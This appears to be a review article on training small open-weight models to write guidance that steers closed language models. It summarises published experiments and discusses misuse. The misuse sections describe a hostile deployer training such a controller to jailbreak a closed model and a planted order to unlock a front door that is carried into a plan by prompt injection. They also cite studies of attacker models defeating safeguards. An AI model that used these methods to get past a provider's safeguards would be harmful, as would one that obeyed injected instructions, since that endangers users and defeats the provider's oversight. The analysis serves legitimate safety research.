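# Small open-weight models that steer closed language models: misuse of the guidance channel and defences against it

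## How a small model steers a closed one

A large language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. According to *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023), companies withhold weights for commercial reasons and because of the risk of misuse. A model that outsiders can reach only through an API is called a closed model. The company that runs it, called the provider, also runs its safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as safety training, classifiers that screen text,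 and account monitoring.

Closed weights make it hard for customers to adapt a model to their needs. A firm that prepares tax returns may want a model that applies one country's filing rules correctly, and a software company may want one that works well with a particular codebase. Either firm could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the firm's own work, but this usually requires access to the weights. Some providers have sold fine-tuning as a service, and *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) calculates its price for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. But the provider still does the training, keeps the weights and decides which models to offer.

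The customer can always change the input, usually by writing better instructions, either by hand or with software that searches for a good wording. But one fixed set of instructions then has to serve every case, and a long set may not fit into the amount of text the model can take in at once. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives both limits as reasons to have a second, much smaller model write fresh instructions for each task.

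The customer must be able to train the second model, called the controller, so it is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the parameters and anyone can run and retrain it. The text the controller adds to a task is called guidance, and may be a plan, a list of subtasks, advice or a profile of the user. The guidance channel is the part of the closed model's input that carries this text. The deployer is whoever builds and runs the combined system, usually a business with an ordinary API account. Controllers can be very small by current standards. Li, Peng and colleagues used models of 220 million and 750 million parameters, and Asawa and colleagues did most of their training runs on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

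### One household task

The Matryoshka preprint gives a worked example from a simulated home, in which the task is "examine the book with the desklamp". The program has to find both objects, bring them together and switch on the lamp, in an order that works.

The controller receives the task first and writes an eight-step plan. The system then passes the task and the plan to the closed model, here OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which turns the plan into program code. The code runs in the simulator and examines the book on the first attempt. The controller contributes only the eight lines of the plan to GPT-3.5's input and writes none of the code that handles the book and the lamp.

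Li and colleagues also show the same small model before it was trained as a controller. Its plan leads to a failed run and an error message. Such errors serve as feedback, showing the controller that its last plan failed and giving some hint of why. The controller then writes a revised plan, and the closed model tries again. The preprint describes this loop for the household task but prints a revised plan only for a maths problem. With the trained controller, the book task needs no second round.

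The loop is not specific to household tasks. A set of software tests or a user's rating of an answer could replace the simulator without changing the rest of the loop. The feedback can prompt a revised plan during a task, and over many tasks it can also serve as the signal that trains the controller to plan better.

### Notation

Call the task $x$, the guidance $g$ and the closed model's answer $y$. The controller draws guidance from a distribution $\pi(g \mid x)$, and the closed model draws its answer from $p(y \mid x, g)$, that is, given both the task and the guidance. Because the controller might write many different things for the same task, the chance of a given answer from the combined system is an average over all of them:

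$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g \pi(g \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, g)$$

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) write the combined system in this form in *ExecTune*, with different letters. Training changes only $\pi$. The other factor, $p$, describes how the closed model responds to a given input and stays as the provider set it.

The combined system can therefore do no better than the closed model would with the best guidance anyone could write, because its success rate is an average over the guidance the controller gives, and an average never exceeds its largest term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller can suggest only two plans for the book task, and that GPT-3.5 succeeds 90% of the time with the first and 40% of the time with the second. If an untrained controller picks each plan with equal probability, the system succeeds 65% of the time. Training the controller to always pick the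 first plan can raise that to 90%, but going higher would require a third plan that works better.

When the goal is harmful, a controller can also elicit from a closed model only what a patient person could elicit with the right wording. But it reduces the effort involved, because once trained, it automatically produces wording suited to each new task, using only the compute needed to run a small model. How much this matters for safety depends on whether effective wordings exist and how hard they are to find by other means.

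Text guidance needs only the ordinary API, both to use a controller and, as Asawa and colleagues stress, to train one. Other steering methods need more access to the model. Some adjust the probabilities of each next word as the model writes, which requires token-level access that many APIs do not provide in full. Others alter the model's internal activations, which requires the ability to run the model oneself.

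### Two kinds of misuse

A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to do what the provider's safeguards exist to prevent. A prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which a third party plants instructions in text that the model processes for that user, such as a web page it has to summarise. The Matryoshka preprint names both as risks of its method, and defending against them falls to different parties.

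In one case the adversary is the deployer, who owns the controller and trains or prompts it to write guidance that works as a jailbreak. The attacker then owns everything on the customer's side of the API: the task, the controller's weights, the feedback and the code that joins the parts. Advising deployers to filter guidance or keep logs is useless because this deployer doesn't want to follow the advice. The developer who published the small model can do little, since anyone who has the weights can retrain them, so defence is left to the closed model's provider.

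The provider of the closed model receives a block of text with no reliable mark to show which words came from a person and which from a controller. It cannot inspect the controller and may not know that one exists. A long, detailed prompt does not prove that a controller is in use, because many honest customers send such prompts too. The provider can still train the closed model to refuse harmful requests whatever text surrounds them, screen inputs and outputs, and monitor each account's activity over time.

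In the other case the deployer is honest and a third party corrupts the system. The attacker can tamper with the controller itself, by spreading altered weights under a trusted name or by slipping bad examples into the training data, or can plant text in something the controller reads. Suppose the household planner runs in a real home and works from a room description that comes partly from outside sources, and someone has hidden in it an order to unlock the front door. If the controller treats the order as part of the task, it may write it into the plan as step five. The closed model then receives the order as guidance from the deployer's own planner, with no sign of where it came from. The closed model might have rejected a stray order in a room description, but it has less reason to reject one in a plan from the component whose job is to write plans.

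Here the deployer wants to defend the system and is able to. It can check where the controller's weights came from, control what goes into training, separate trusted inputs from untrusted ones, and inspect guidance before passing it on. It can also limit what the closed model may do, so that a corrupted plan cannot give it more access. The provider shares the deployer's interest in preventing attacks and can help by making the closed model harder to mislead.

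A defence that works well in one case can therefore be irrelevant in the other. A filter that the deployer places between the controller and the closed model may catch the order about the door, but a hostile deployer will leave the filter out.

### From keywords to strategies

The idea of training one model to write for another developed into its current form over about three years. Each research group has used its own names for the parts.

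| Method | Controller | Closed model | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional Stimulus Prompting (2023) | policy model | black-box LLM | directional stimulus |
| Matryoshka, later Matryoshka Pilot (2024) | white-box controller | black-box generator | intermediate guidance |
| Advisor Models (2025) | advisor | student, or black-box model | advice |
| ExecTune (2026) | guide | core | strategy |

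Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Microsoft published Directional Stimulus Prompting in February 2023. Its controller gave the closed model short hints. For news articles, it supplied keywords that the summary should mention, and ChatGPT wrote a summary around them. For dialogue, it supplied labels for the intention behind the reply, and for reasoning problems, it supplied a phrase to prompt step-by-step reasoning. The controller wrote its hint once, from the task alone, before the closed model produced any output.

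A different Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Google DeepMind first posted Matryoshka in October 2024. It treated the closed model as an environment in which the controller acts, much as a game-playing program acts in a game. The controller could break a task into parts and respond to what came back, as in the household loop. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) presented the work under a new name, *Matryoshka Pilot*, at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

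Both methods started the controller off with labelled examples of good guidance and fixed the form of that guidance for each task. Advisor Models, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Bespoke Labs, dropped both requirements. It was first released in 2025 and later published at ICML 2026. Its controller can write any advice in ordinary language and learns from the score of the final answer. Asawa and colleagues tried several arrangements of the exchange. In one, the closed model makes a first attempt, the controller comments on it, and the closed model revises. They chose this partly to limit the damage from bad advice, since the closed model already has its own answer to work from. In longer tasks, the controller gives new advice at intervals, or the closed model requests it as needed. Because the advice is in plain language, a controller trained with one closed model can also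 steer another (known as transfer).

Moving from keywords to free-text advice affects the potential for misuse as well as performance. Keywords for a news summary leave little room for anything else, and software can compare them with the article. Free text can carry any instruction, and checking it requires judging what it means.

ExecTune, which a group at Amazon's AWS AI posted in April 2026, brought back some structure. Its controller must put the strategy inside a marked block that a simple program can recognise, and the training discourages it from giving away the final answer there. The block makes it easy to check that a strategy is present and well formed, but a harmful instruction can be well formed too. Lingam and colleagues focus mainly on whether the closed model can follow the strategy it receives, and they call the chance of this "executability". In the invented example above,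 if a successful run counts as a plan well followed, the untrained controller's executability is 65%, its success rate when picking between its two plans. A plain plan that the closed model can carry out scores better on this measure than a clever one it misreads. ExecTune's experiments cover only tasks in which the controller writes one strategy and the closed model carries it out once, without the feedback and revised plans of the household example.

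## Experiments on helpful steering

There is no answer key for guidance such as a plan for solving a maths problem, even when the problem itself has a correct answer. Matryoshka Pilot, Advisor Models and ExecTune therefore passed the controller's guidance to the closed model, scored the output, and used the scores to train the controller.

### Pairs of plans

The controller in Matryoshka Pilot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate examples, a step called supervised warm-up. For the household tasks, GPT-3.5 attempted 400 training tasks, doing both the planning and the acting, and the researchers kept the plans from 277 successful runs. For maths, they took 216 plans from GPT-3.5's solutions to GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems.

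Next came preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The controller and GPT-3.5 ran each of 8,810 household training tasks eight times. When a task had both successes and failures, the researchers could pair a plan that worked ($g^+$) with one that didn't ($g^-$), and they collected 4,844 pairs this way. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the controller to make this quantity small:

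$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(g^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(g^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(g^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(g^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the differences count. The quantity shrinks as the new controller becomes more likely than the old one to write the successful plan and less likely to write the failed plan. The researchers then repeated the process with the improved controller, which failed less often, so the second round added only 1,586 pairs.

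With the trained controller, GPT-3.5 completed 96.27% of 134 household test tasks. AdaPlanner, an earlier method in which GPT-3.5 plans and acts without a controller, completed 88.06%. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 80.9% when prompted to reason step by step and 93.1% with the controller. (The 93.1% comes from the final version of the paper, and the 2024 preprint gave 91.1%.)

Training the controller accounts for only a small part of the GSM8K gain. GPT-3.5 scored 89.6% with an untrained Llama as the controller, and the same when it wrote its own plans. When Li and colleagues replaced Llama with Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 93.2% before preference optimisation and 93.6% after. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the rest of the system, which splits each problem into parts and lets GPT-3.5 try again after a failure.

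The retries make the comparison with 80.9% doubtful. GPT-3.5 may revise its code up to six times, after which the controller can write a new plan. Li and colleagues write that a retry follows when the code crashes or "does not produce the expected answer", but a deployed system would not have the expected answer. If the researchers checked against the answer key during testing, their system had several guesses at each problem, while the step-by-step baseline had one. Their worked example suggests that they did, since a wrong first answer leads to a second plan. The example contains an error, however, because the code printed for the second attempt is the same as the first and would give the same wrong answer. A stronger baseline, which scored 86.4%, could also retry six times, but only when its code failed to run.

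Retries are less of a problem in the household tests, because the simulator gives feedback that a real device could also give. In the 2024 preprint, the trained controller exceeded 95% without retries. But the result depends heavily on the controller. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system completed 88.81% of the tasks, one task more than AdaPlanner.

Training took little money or compute in either case. Li and colleagues estimate that collecting the data cost $90.80 in API fees for GSM8K and $282 for the household tasks, and that the preference training took about six GPU-hours.

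### Advice scored by the final answer

Asawa and colleagues used no examples of good guidance. They trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a numerical reward tells it how well each attempt went. For each task, the controller writes a group of eight pieces of advice, the closed model answers once with each, and a program scores the answers. The method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

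$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes advice with a positive $A_i$ more likely and advice with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose two of eight pieces of advice lead to a correct tax calculation, which earns a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the controller moves towards the two and away from the six. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the controller learns nothing from that task.

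Training the small model takes many calls to the closed model. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 200 training examples, each used 20 times with eight calls each time, need 32,000 calls, which would cost thousands of dollars with a model like GPT-5. They trained with cheaper closed models instead and used the expensive ones only for testing.

Among the tasks that called for specialised reasoning, Asawa and colleagues got their largest gain on a strong model from RuleArena, a benchmark of rule-following tasks. The tax portion gives the model a taxpayer's details and the complete filing instructions, and asks how much the person owes or gets back. A controller trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised that model's accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%. The same controller raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 percentage points, which the abstract gives as a relative improvement of 27.4%.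 They used only the easiest level, which has 100 cases, and kept 25 of them for testing. One run over 25 cases can only give a multiple of 4%, so the published figures must be averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but with so few cases, a different set of taxpayers could still have given a noticeably different result.

A second experiment tried to make a coding agent faster. The agent, a closed model working in a loop with a file system and tests, had to fix faults in a Python library called Tenacity, and the controller gave it new advice after every five steps. An unresolved fault earned no reward. A resolved one earned

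$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40}$$

so a fix in 10 steps was worth 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps 0.625. On 49 test faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 19.1 steps on average to 14.4 and resolved the same share, 61.2%. That is a cut of 24.6%. The abstract credits this figure to Gemini 3 Pro, but according to the body of the paper Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a cut of about 17%. The advice also became shorter with training. For one fault, the untrained controller wrote a long general plan with a sample fix, and the trained controller wrote two sentences and one search command to run first.

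Asawa and colleagues also tested whether a controller could learn users' unstated preferences. GPT-4o mini had to write reviews for named users, each with a preferred length that the prompt didn't give. One user, Matei, wanted ten words. Before training, the controller's advice was to write him 500 to 600 words about *Frankenstein*, and after training it was to write 8 to 10. The average reward across all five users reached 0.94 out of 1. In a larger version with 100 users, GPT-4o mini earned 0.62 alone. Listing everyone's preferences in its prompt raised this only to 0.63, while a few sentences of advice from the controller, chosen for each user, raised it to 0.85.

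To measure how much a deployer loses by having no access to the weights, the researchers used an open-weight model in place of the closed one, so that they could also train it directly. The task was translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. Translations were scored with chrF, which measures how closely the characters of two texts match on a scale up to 100. Direct training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.17 to 42.38. A Qwen controller with three billion parameters, steering the same model through text alone, raised the score to 38.98, achieving about 70% of the gain from direct training.

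### Plans the closed model can carry out

ExecTune's controller, Qwen3-1.7B, is the smallest in these experiments. To build its first training set, Lingam and colleagues gave a much stronger model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, a problem and its solution and had it write a strategy. The target closed model then attempted the problem using that strategy. If it failed, the stronger model revised the strategy and the closed model tried again. Only strategies that led to a success went into the training set.

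The paper includes a guarantee for this kind of selection. Let $q$ be the chance that the closed model succeeds with a given strategy. Test each strategy $K$ times and accept it if the share of successes is at least $\tau$. If $A$ is the share of proposed strategies that pass, then the average $q$ among accepted strategies is at least

$$(\tau - \eta)\left(1 - \frac{e^{-2K\eta^2}}{A}\right)$$

for any positive $\eta$ (a margin for error, unrelated to the $\eta$ above). The second factor allows for bad strategies that pass by luck. Take a threshold of 80% and suppose that half of all proposals pass. With 50 trials per strategy and the best choice of $\eta$, accepted strategies succeed at least 58% of the time on average. With five trials, the formula guarantees only about 26%. A single lucky success is weak evidence that a plan is good.

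After imitating the accepted strategies, the controller was trained with reinforcement learning. The reward depended mainly on the closed model's success. It also included bonuses for a well-formed strategy and for quality as scored by another model, and a penalty for guidance that made the closed model do worse than it did alone.

On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 70.89% alone and 75.97% with three similar worked examples in its prompt. It scored 73.46% with an untrained controller, 81.05% with a controller trained to imitate accepted strategies, and 93.56% with the full method. Lingam and colleagues also trained a controller with the Advisor Models recipe, and Haiku scored 84.61% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger and more expensive model, scored 90.90% without help.

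Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.39% on these problems on its own, slightly better than the closed model it was meant to help. A controller that can solve a problem can put most of the solution steps into its strategy, and the scoring model's check for leaked answers may not catch all of this. The paper gives no score for the trained controller working alone, so it is unclear how much of the 22.67-point gain comes from better planning and how much from the controller's better arithmetic.

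The programming results are more convincing on this point. On KodCode, a set of coding problems with automatic tests, Qwen3-1.7B solved 47.47% alone and Claude 3 Haiku solved 68.69%. Together, with the trained controller, they solved 84.00%, so guidance from a model that was clearly worse at the task improved the better model's score by 15 points. On HumanEval, another set of coding problems, not used in training, Claude 3 Haiku rose from 73.17% to 91.46%.

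### Transfer between closed models

The GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro results already involve transfer, because Asawa and colleagues had trained both controllers with weaker models from the same companies. They also tested controllers on models from other companies. The coding controller, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut GPT-5's steps from 8.1 to 7.1, and GPT-5 resolved no fewer faults. The review-length controller, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. In Kalamang translation, a controller trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 40.2 to 45.1.

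Li and colleagues found transfer too, but much of the gain also appeared with an untrained controller. They trained a controller with GPT-4o mini to summarise a user's history, then used it with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's accuracy at predicting which tag a user would give a film rose from 36.8% to 50.4% with the trained controller and to 50.5% with an untrained one. Gemini evidently benefited from having the summary, and training the controller added nothing on this task. Training did help with predicting product ratings from one to five stars, where the average error fell from 0.546 to 0.365 with an untrained controller and to 0.298 with a trained one.

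Claude can follow a plain-language instruction to write ten words, or to search for a term before opening files, as easily as GPT can. Asawa and colleagues note that a controller still helps most with the closed model it trained with, since it partly learns how that model responds to wording. Transfer saves a deployer most of the cost of training and lets a controller remain useful after the closed model it was built for is retired.

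### Tasks with little to gain

A controller can help only if it adds something the closed model lacks. Asawa and colleagues trained one with GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, and found no significant improvement. They argue that closed models are already good at this kind of mathematics and that a seven-billion-parameter controller has nothing to add. Li and colleagues do report an improvement on MATH-500, with further gains from more rounds of planning. Their system lets the closed model revise its work after feedback, as in the GSM8K tests, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

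On Kalamang translation, the gain from the controller was smaller for the stronger closed model. The controller raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. GPT-5's gain is statistically significant ($p \approx 0.03$) but of little practical use. A human expert scored 51.6, so GPT-5 had less room to improve, and it could apparently already do much of what the controller helps with. GPT-5.2's tax result shows that a strong model can still gain a lot on a task with long, unfamiliar rules. The size of the gain seems to depend on what the closed model lacks for the task, which its general ability predicts only roughly.

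Asawa and colleagues tried giving the coding agent a tool for requesting advice, but frontier models rarely called it. The successful designs added the advice to the closed model's input automatically.

### When guidance makes the closed model worse

Most of these experiments include a run with an untrained controller, which incidentally tests how a closed model responds to poor advice.

| Task | Closed model | No controller | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
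|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software faults resolved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Household tasks | GPT-3.5 | 88.06% (AdaPlanner) | 81.34% | 96.27% |
| Kalamang translation (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.89% | 73.46% | 93.56% |
| KodCode | Claude 3 Haiku | 68.69% | 72.56% | 84.00% |

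The tax result comes closest to misuse. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 mini drafted an answer, received comments and then revised. It could have kept every draft, but its score fell by 12.8 points, which means that it changed more correct answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

Some of that loss may come from the request to revise rather than the advice. Asawa and colleagues connect it to earlier work on "overthinking", in which models spoil good answers by reconsidering them. The paper does not include a run in which the model had to revise without advice, which would have separated the two causes. They also tested GEPA, a method that searches for one fixed set of instructions. It reached 58.4%, better than the untrained controller but still below GPT-4.1 mini alone.

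The cause is easier to see in the household tests. The untrained controller did worst on tasks such as "examine the book with the desklamp". GPT-3.5 completed 11.11% of these under its guidance, against 66.67% with AdaPlanner. For the desk lamp task, the controller's plan left out switching on the lamp and ended with an order to examine the book. GPT-3.5 followed the plan and wrote code for an "examine" command that the simulator does not have. A stronger planner would not necessarily have done better. When GPT-4o mini wrote the plans, GPT-3.5 completed only 57.46% of all household tasks, far fewer than with the untrained Llama.

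Steering harmed the coding agent in a different way. Its untrained controller had instructions to encourage efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished in 13.7 steps instead of 19.1 but resolved fewer faults. Asawa and colleagues also asked for efficiency in Gemini's own prompt, which made no measurable difference. Repeated advice during the task changed the model's behaviour where a single standing instruction did not.

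Poor guidance did no damage in the ExecTune experiments, where even untrained controllers helped a little. This may be because Lingam and colleagues prompt the closed model to consider the strategy if it seems reasonable and otherwise to use its own approach. In their review task, Asawa and colleagues instead prompt the closed model to follow the advice. The experiments also differ in their tasks, models and controllers, so they cannot isolate the effect of this wording, but a deployer could test it easily.

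Irrelevant advice appears to be safer than bad advice. Asawa and colleagues tested controllers trained for review length and teaching style on MATH-500, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy hardly changed. A similar check with a GPT-5 model also found no loss. But advice about the length of a review is irrelevant to a calculation. The tax and household controllers gave advice about the task itself, and the closed models had to judge whether it was right.

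### No test of refusals

In all of these experiments, the deployer wanted the closed model to succeed at something its provider had no reason to prevent, so the guidance did not conflict with the model's safety training. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and guidance towards answering one would have to overcome that training. An increase of 20 points on a maths test therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a controller could get a closed model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

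None of the three groups measured refusals or gave their systems harmful requests, although Li and colleagues warn of jailbreaks in their impact statement. Lingam and colleagues penalise strategies that harm the closed model's behaviour, but by harm they mean lowering its score on the task.

The losses under poor advice don't show how much damage a malicious controller could do. An untrained controller's mistakes point in no particular direction, but an attacker would train a controller towards a chosen outcome. That might do more damage than random error, or it might fail because the closed model detects the guidance's purpose. GPT-4.1 mini's lost points show that a closed model can accept wrong advice on a tax return. They don't show whether it would follow an instruction to send the taxpayer's details to a stranger, since a model that misses tax errors could still refuse such an instruction.

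Transfer between models has the same limitation. Writing a ten-word review is the same task for Claude and GPT, but their providers train them separately on what to refuse, so guidance that affects one model's refusals may not affect the other's.

Each group had a trained controller connected to a working closed model, so it could easily have run a standard set of harmful requests with and without the controller and counted the refusals. This would have shown whether ordinary, well-meant guidance accidentally weakens a closed model's safeguards, though not what a determined attacker can achieve.

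## Can guidance defeat a closed model's safeguards?

In the impact statement of the final version of the Matryoshka Pilot paper, Li and colleagues call it a significant concern that someone could use the small model to jailbreak a closed one, inject malicious instructions into it, or produce harmful content such as misinformation and hate speech. Under limitations, they add that attackers could use guidance to extract sensitive information from the closed model, or collect toxic text from it to train other models.

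Neither passage proposes a defence, and none of the paper's experiments tests these risks. The only precaution in the impact statement is that the group opted out of human review of its API use to protect research data. That is sensible for privacy, but human review is also one way providers can notice misuse.

Asawa and colleagues write in their impact statement that their work has many potential societal consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight. ICML offers this wording as a default, so it doesn't show that the group considered jailbreaks and ruled them out. Experiments in which researchers used one language model to attack another provide better evidence.

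### The case for a distinct risk

Writing a jailbreak by hand takes skill and patience, and a provider can train its model to resist one that becomes well known. A controller might learn to write jailbreaks from outcomes alone, without access to the closed model's weights. It would write new text for each task, so the provider would have no fixed phrase to block. Its skill might also transfer to other closed models.

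An attacker who owns the controller can also remove its refusals, which would otherwise hinder the attack. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports experiments in which language models attacked one another. The more often an attacking model refused, the less harmful its target's responses were (rank correlation −0.93).

Such refusals give little protection once the weights are public. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed them from 22 open-weight models with a small amount of further training. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* on technical safeguards describes methods for preventing such misuse of open-weight models as immature, but cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the original training data holds up better than adding protections later.

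In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) expected that training a weak model to exploit a strong one would enable more misuse, but they did not test this.

### The case that it adds little

Guidance reaches the closed model as part of a prompt, so the same safeguards apply to it as to anything else a customer sends. An attacker can also produce attacks in other ways, such as by prompting a larger model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. A trained controller is a distinct risk only if the training achieves something that these easier methods don't.

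Training the controller could be difficult. A controller trained as in Advisor Models learns nothing from a task when all eight pieces of advice fail, which would happen on about 92% of tasks if the closed model refused 99% of the time. A controller learning to plan tax calculations has an easier start, because the closed model already gets most of them right. Strong refusals would make training slow and expensive, though not impossible.

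A small model may also be too weak to mislead a large one. The controller has to disguise the purpose of the attack, and the closed model may be better at recognising that purpose than the controller is at hiding it.

### Weak attackers and strong targets

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much this difference in ability matters. They used models without refusals to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. In over 150 of these, the target was a closed reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The attackers followed written instructions and had no special training in attacking models. Each had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any try worked.

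The researchers took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, as a measure of its general capability. If the attacker answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and the target a share $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The gap is negative when the attacker is the weaker model. For a typical target, the share $s$ of harmful requests that succeed then follows

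$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

For two hypothetical models with exam scores of 50% and 85%, the formula predicts that the weaker model will succeed on about 2% of requests when it attacks the stronger one, and that the stronger will succeed on 90% when it attacks the weaker. If the two models are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 31%. A controller with seven or eight billion parameters is the weaker model when it attacks a frontier model, so it will usually fail if it is no better at attacking than its exam score suggests.

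The gap can also close over time, because a deployed model keeps the capability it had at release while new open-weight models improve. A system that was once safe from them may become vulnerable. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to retest existing systems when someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

The formula is a rough guide, especially at the extremes. For gaps below −3.5, it predicts success on about 0.1% of requests or fewer, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the measured rates there did not exceed 20%. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them to refuse. The exam is also an imperfect measure of attackers. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science sections, which may have something in common with persuasion,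 and less strongly with their scores in science and mathematics.

The biggest limitation for this question is that the attacking models had not been trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model with such training might do much better than its exam score implies. They add that models trained to jailbreak one target have often done poorly against newer targets.

### Other evidence on capability

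*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* supports the trend, using model size instead of exam scores. Attackers tended to elicit more harm from targets when they were larger relative to those targets. The correlation between average harm and the logarithm of the size ratio was 0.51, so relative size accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation.

In tests on tool-using agents, the relationship between capability and robustness is less clear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack agents and finds little or no consistent relationship between the two. A later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), found a weak correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.3$). Within the Claude family, the more capable model was more robust,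 with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that did better work were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack.

These results contradict Panfilov and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The results relate success to the target's capability alone, and an agent that follows a planted instruction has failed in a different way from a chatbot that answers a harmful question. But they do make it unwise to treat a closed model as safe because it is capable, since the way its developer trained it matters at least as much.

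A small experiment in *ACEA* (2026) suggests the same. The same attack, with the same weak defence in place, had a success rate of 0% against one target model and 70% against another. The exact figures are not very reliable, because three runs of one pairing gave 20%, 0% and 20%, and one of the paper's four targets was tested against the attacker in a different state from the others.

### Attacks on current closed models

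A success rate of a few per cent can still matter to a provider that handles millions of requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open-weight models that do not refuse requests to attack three of Anthropic's closed models, with 7,826 harmful requests and two attack methods. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

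The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst, but part of the difference may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a model with 32 billion parameters against the first two targets and a newer one with 27 billion against Fable 5.1.

Franco also tried fixed templates on the two older targets, and these worked in at most 0.17% of attempts. Text written afresh for each request did far better, which supports one part of the case for concern. But the attacking models weren't trained to write such text, and they were several times larger than the controllers in the steering experiments. The study therefore shows that a mid-sized open-weight model can sometimes get past current safeguards, but not whether a smaller model trained for the task would do as well.

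Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, report a much higher overall success rate of 97.14%. Four reasoning models attacked nine target models with 70 harmful requests. The percentage matches 68 out of 70, which suggests that a request counted as a success if it worked in any of the 36 attacker-target pairings. If so, almost every request worked in at least one pairing, but the figure doesn't measure the risk that a single attacker poses to a well-protected target. At least two of the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, are also far larger than a typical controller.

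### Attackers trained on outcomes

The closest thing to a hostile controller in published research is a small model that learns by trial and error to attack a larger one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reviews prompt injection attackers of this kind. One from 2025 succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the strongest models of the time. A model can therefore learn to manipulate a closed model just from whether its attacks succeed, without access to the closed model's weights.

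Kurakin and colleagues note that these attacker models tend to produce similar attacks, which should make the attacks easier to defend against. Most developers have kept their attacker models private for fear of misuse. The Google DeepMind group tested the one that is publicly available and found a very low success rate, even against models of the previous generation. Someone who relied on a published model would therefore gain little from it, while someone with the skill and money to train a new one might do better. A provider can do better. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own attacker model had some success against every model it trained against.

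The two reviews differ on how well attacks transfer. Kurakin and colleagues, summarising research on prompt injection, write that attacks developed for one target work reasonably well on others. Panfilov and colleagues, summarising research on jailbreaks, stress how often trained attackers fail against newer models. Both may be right, since they cover different kinds of attack.

In their own experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used much more capable attackers. They built 100 simulated tasks and tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Every target became less resistant as the attackers became more capable, including Gemini models that had held up well in public tests. The researchers had switched off the protections Google places around its models, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

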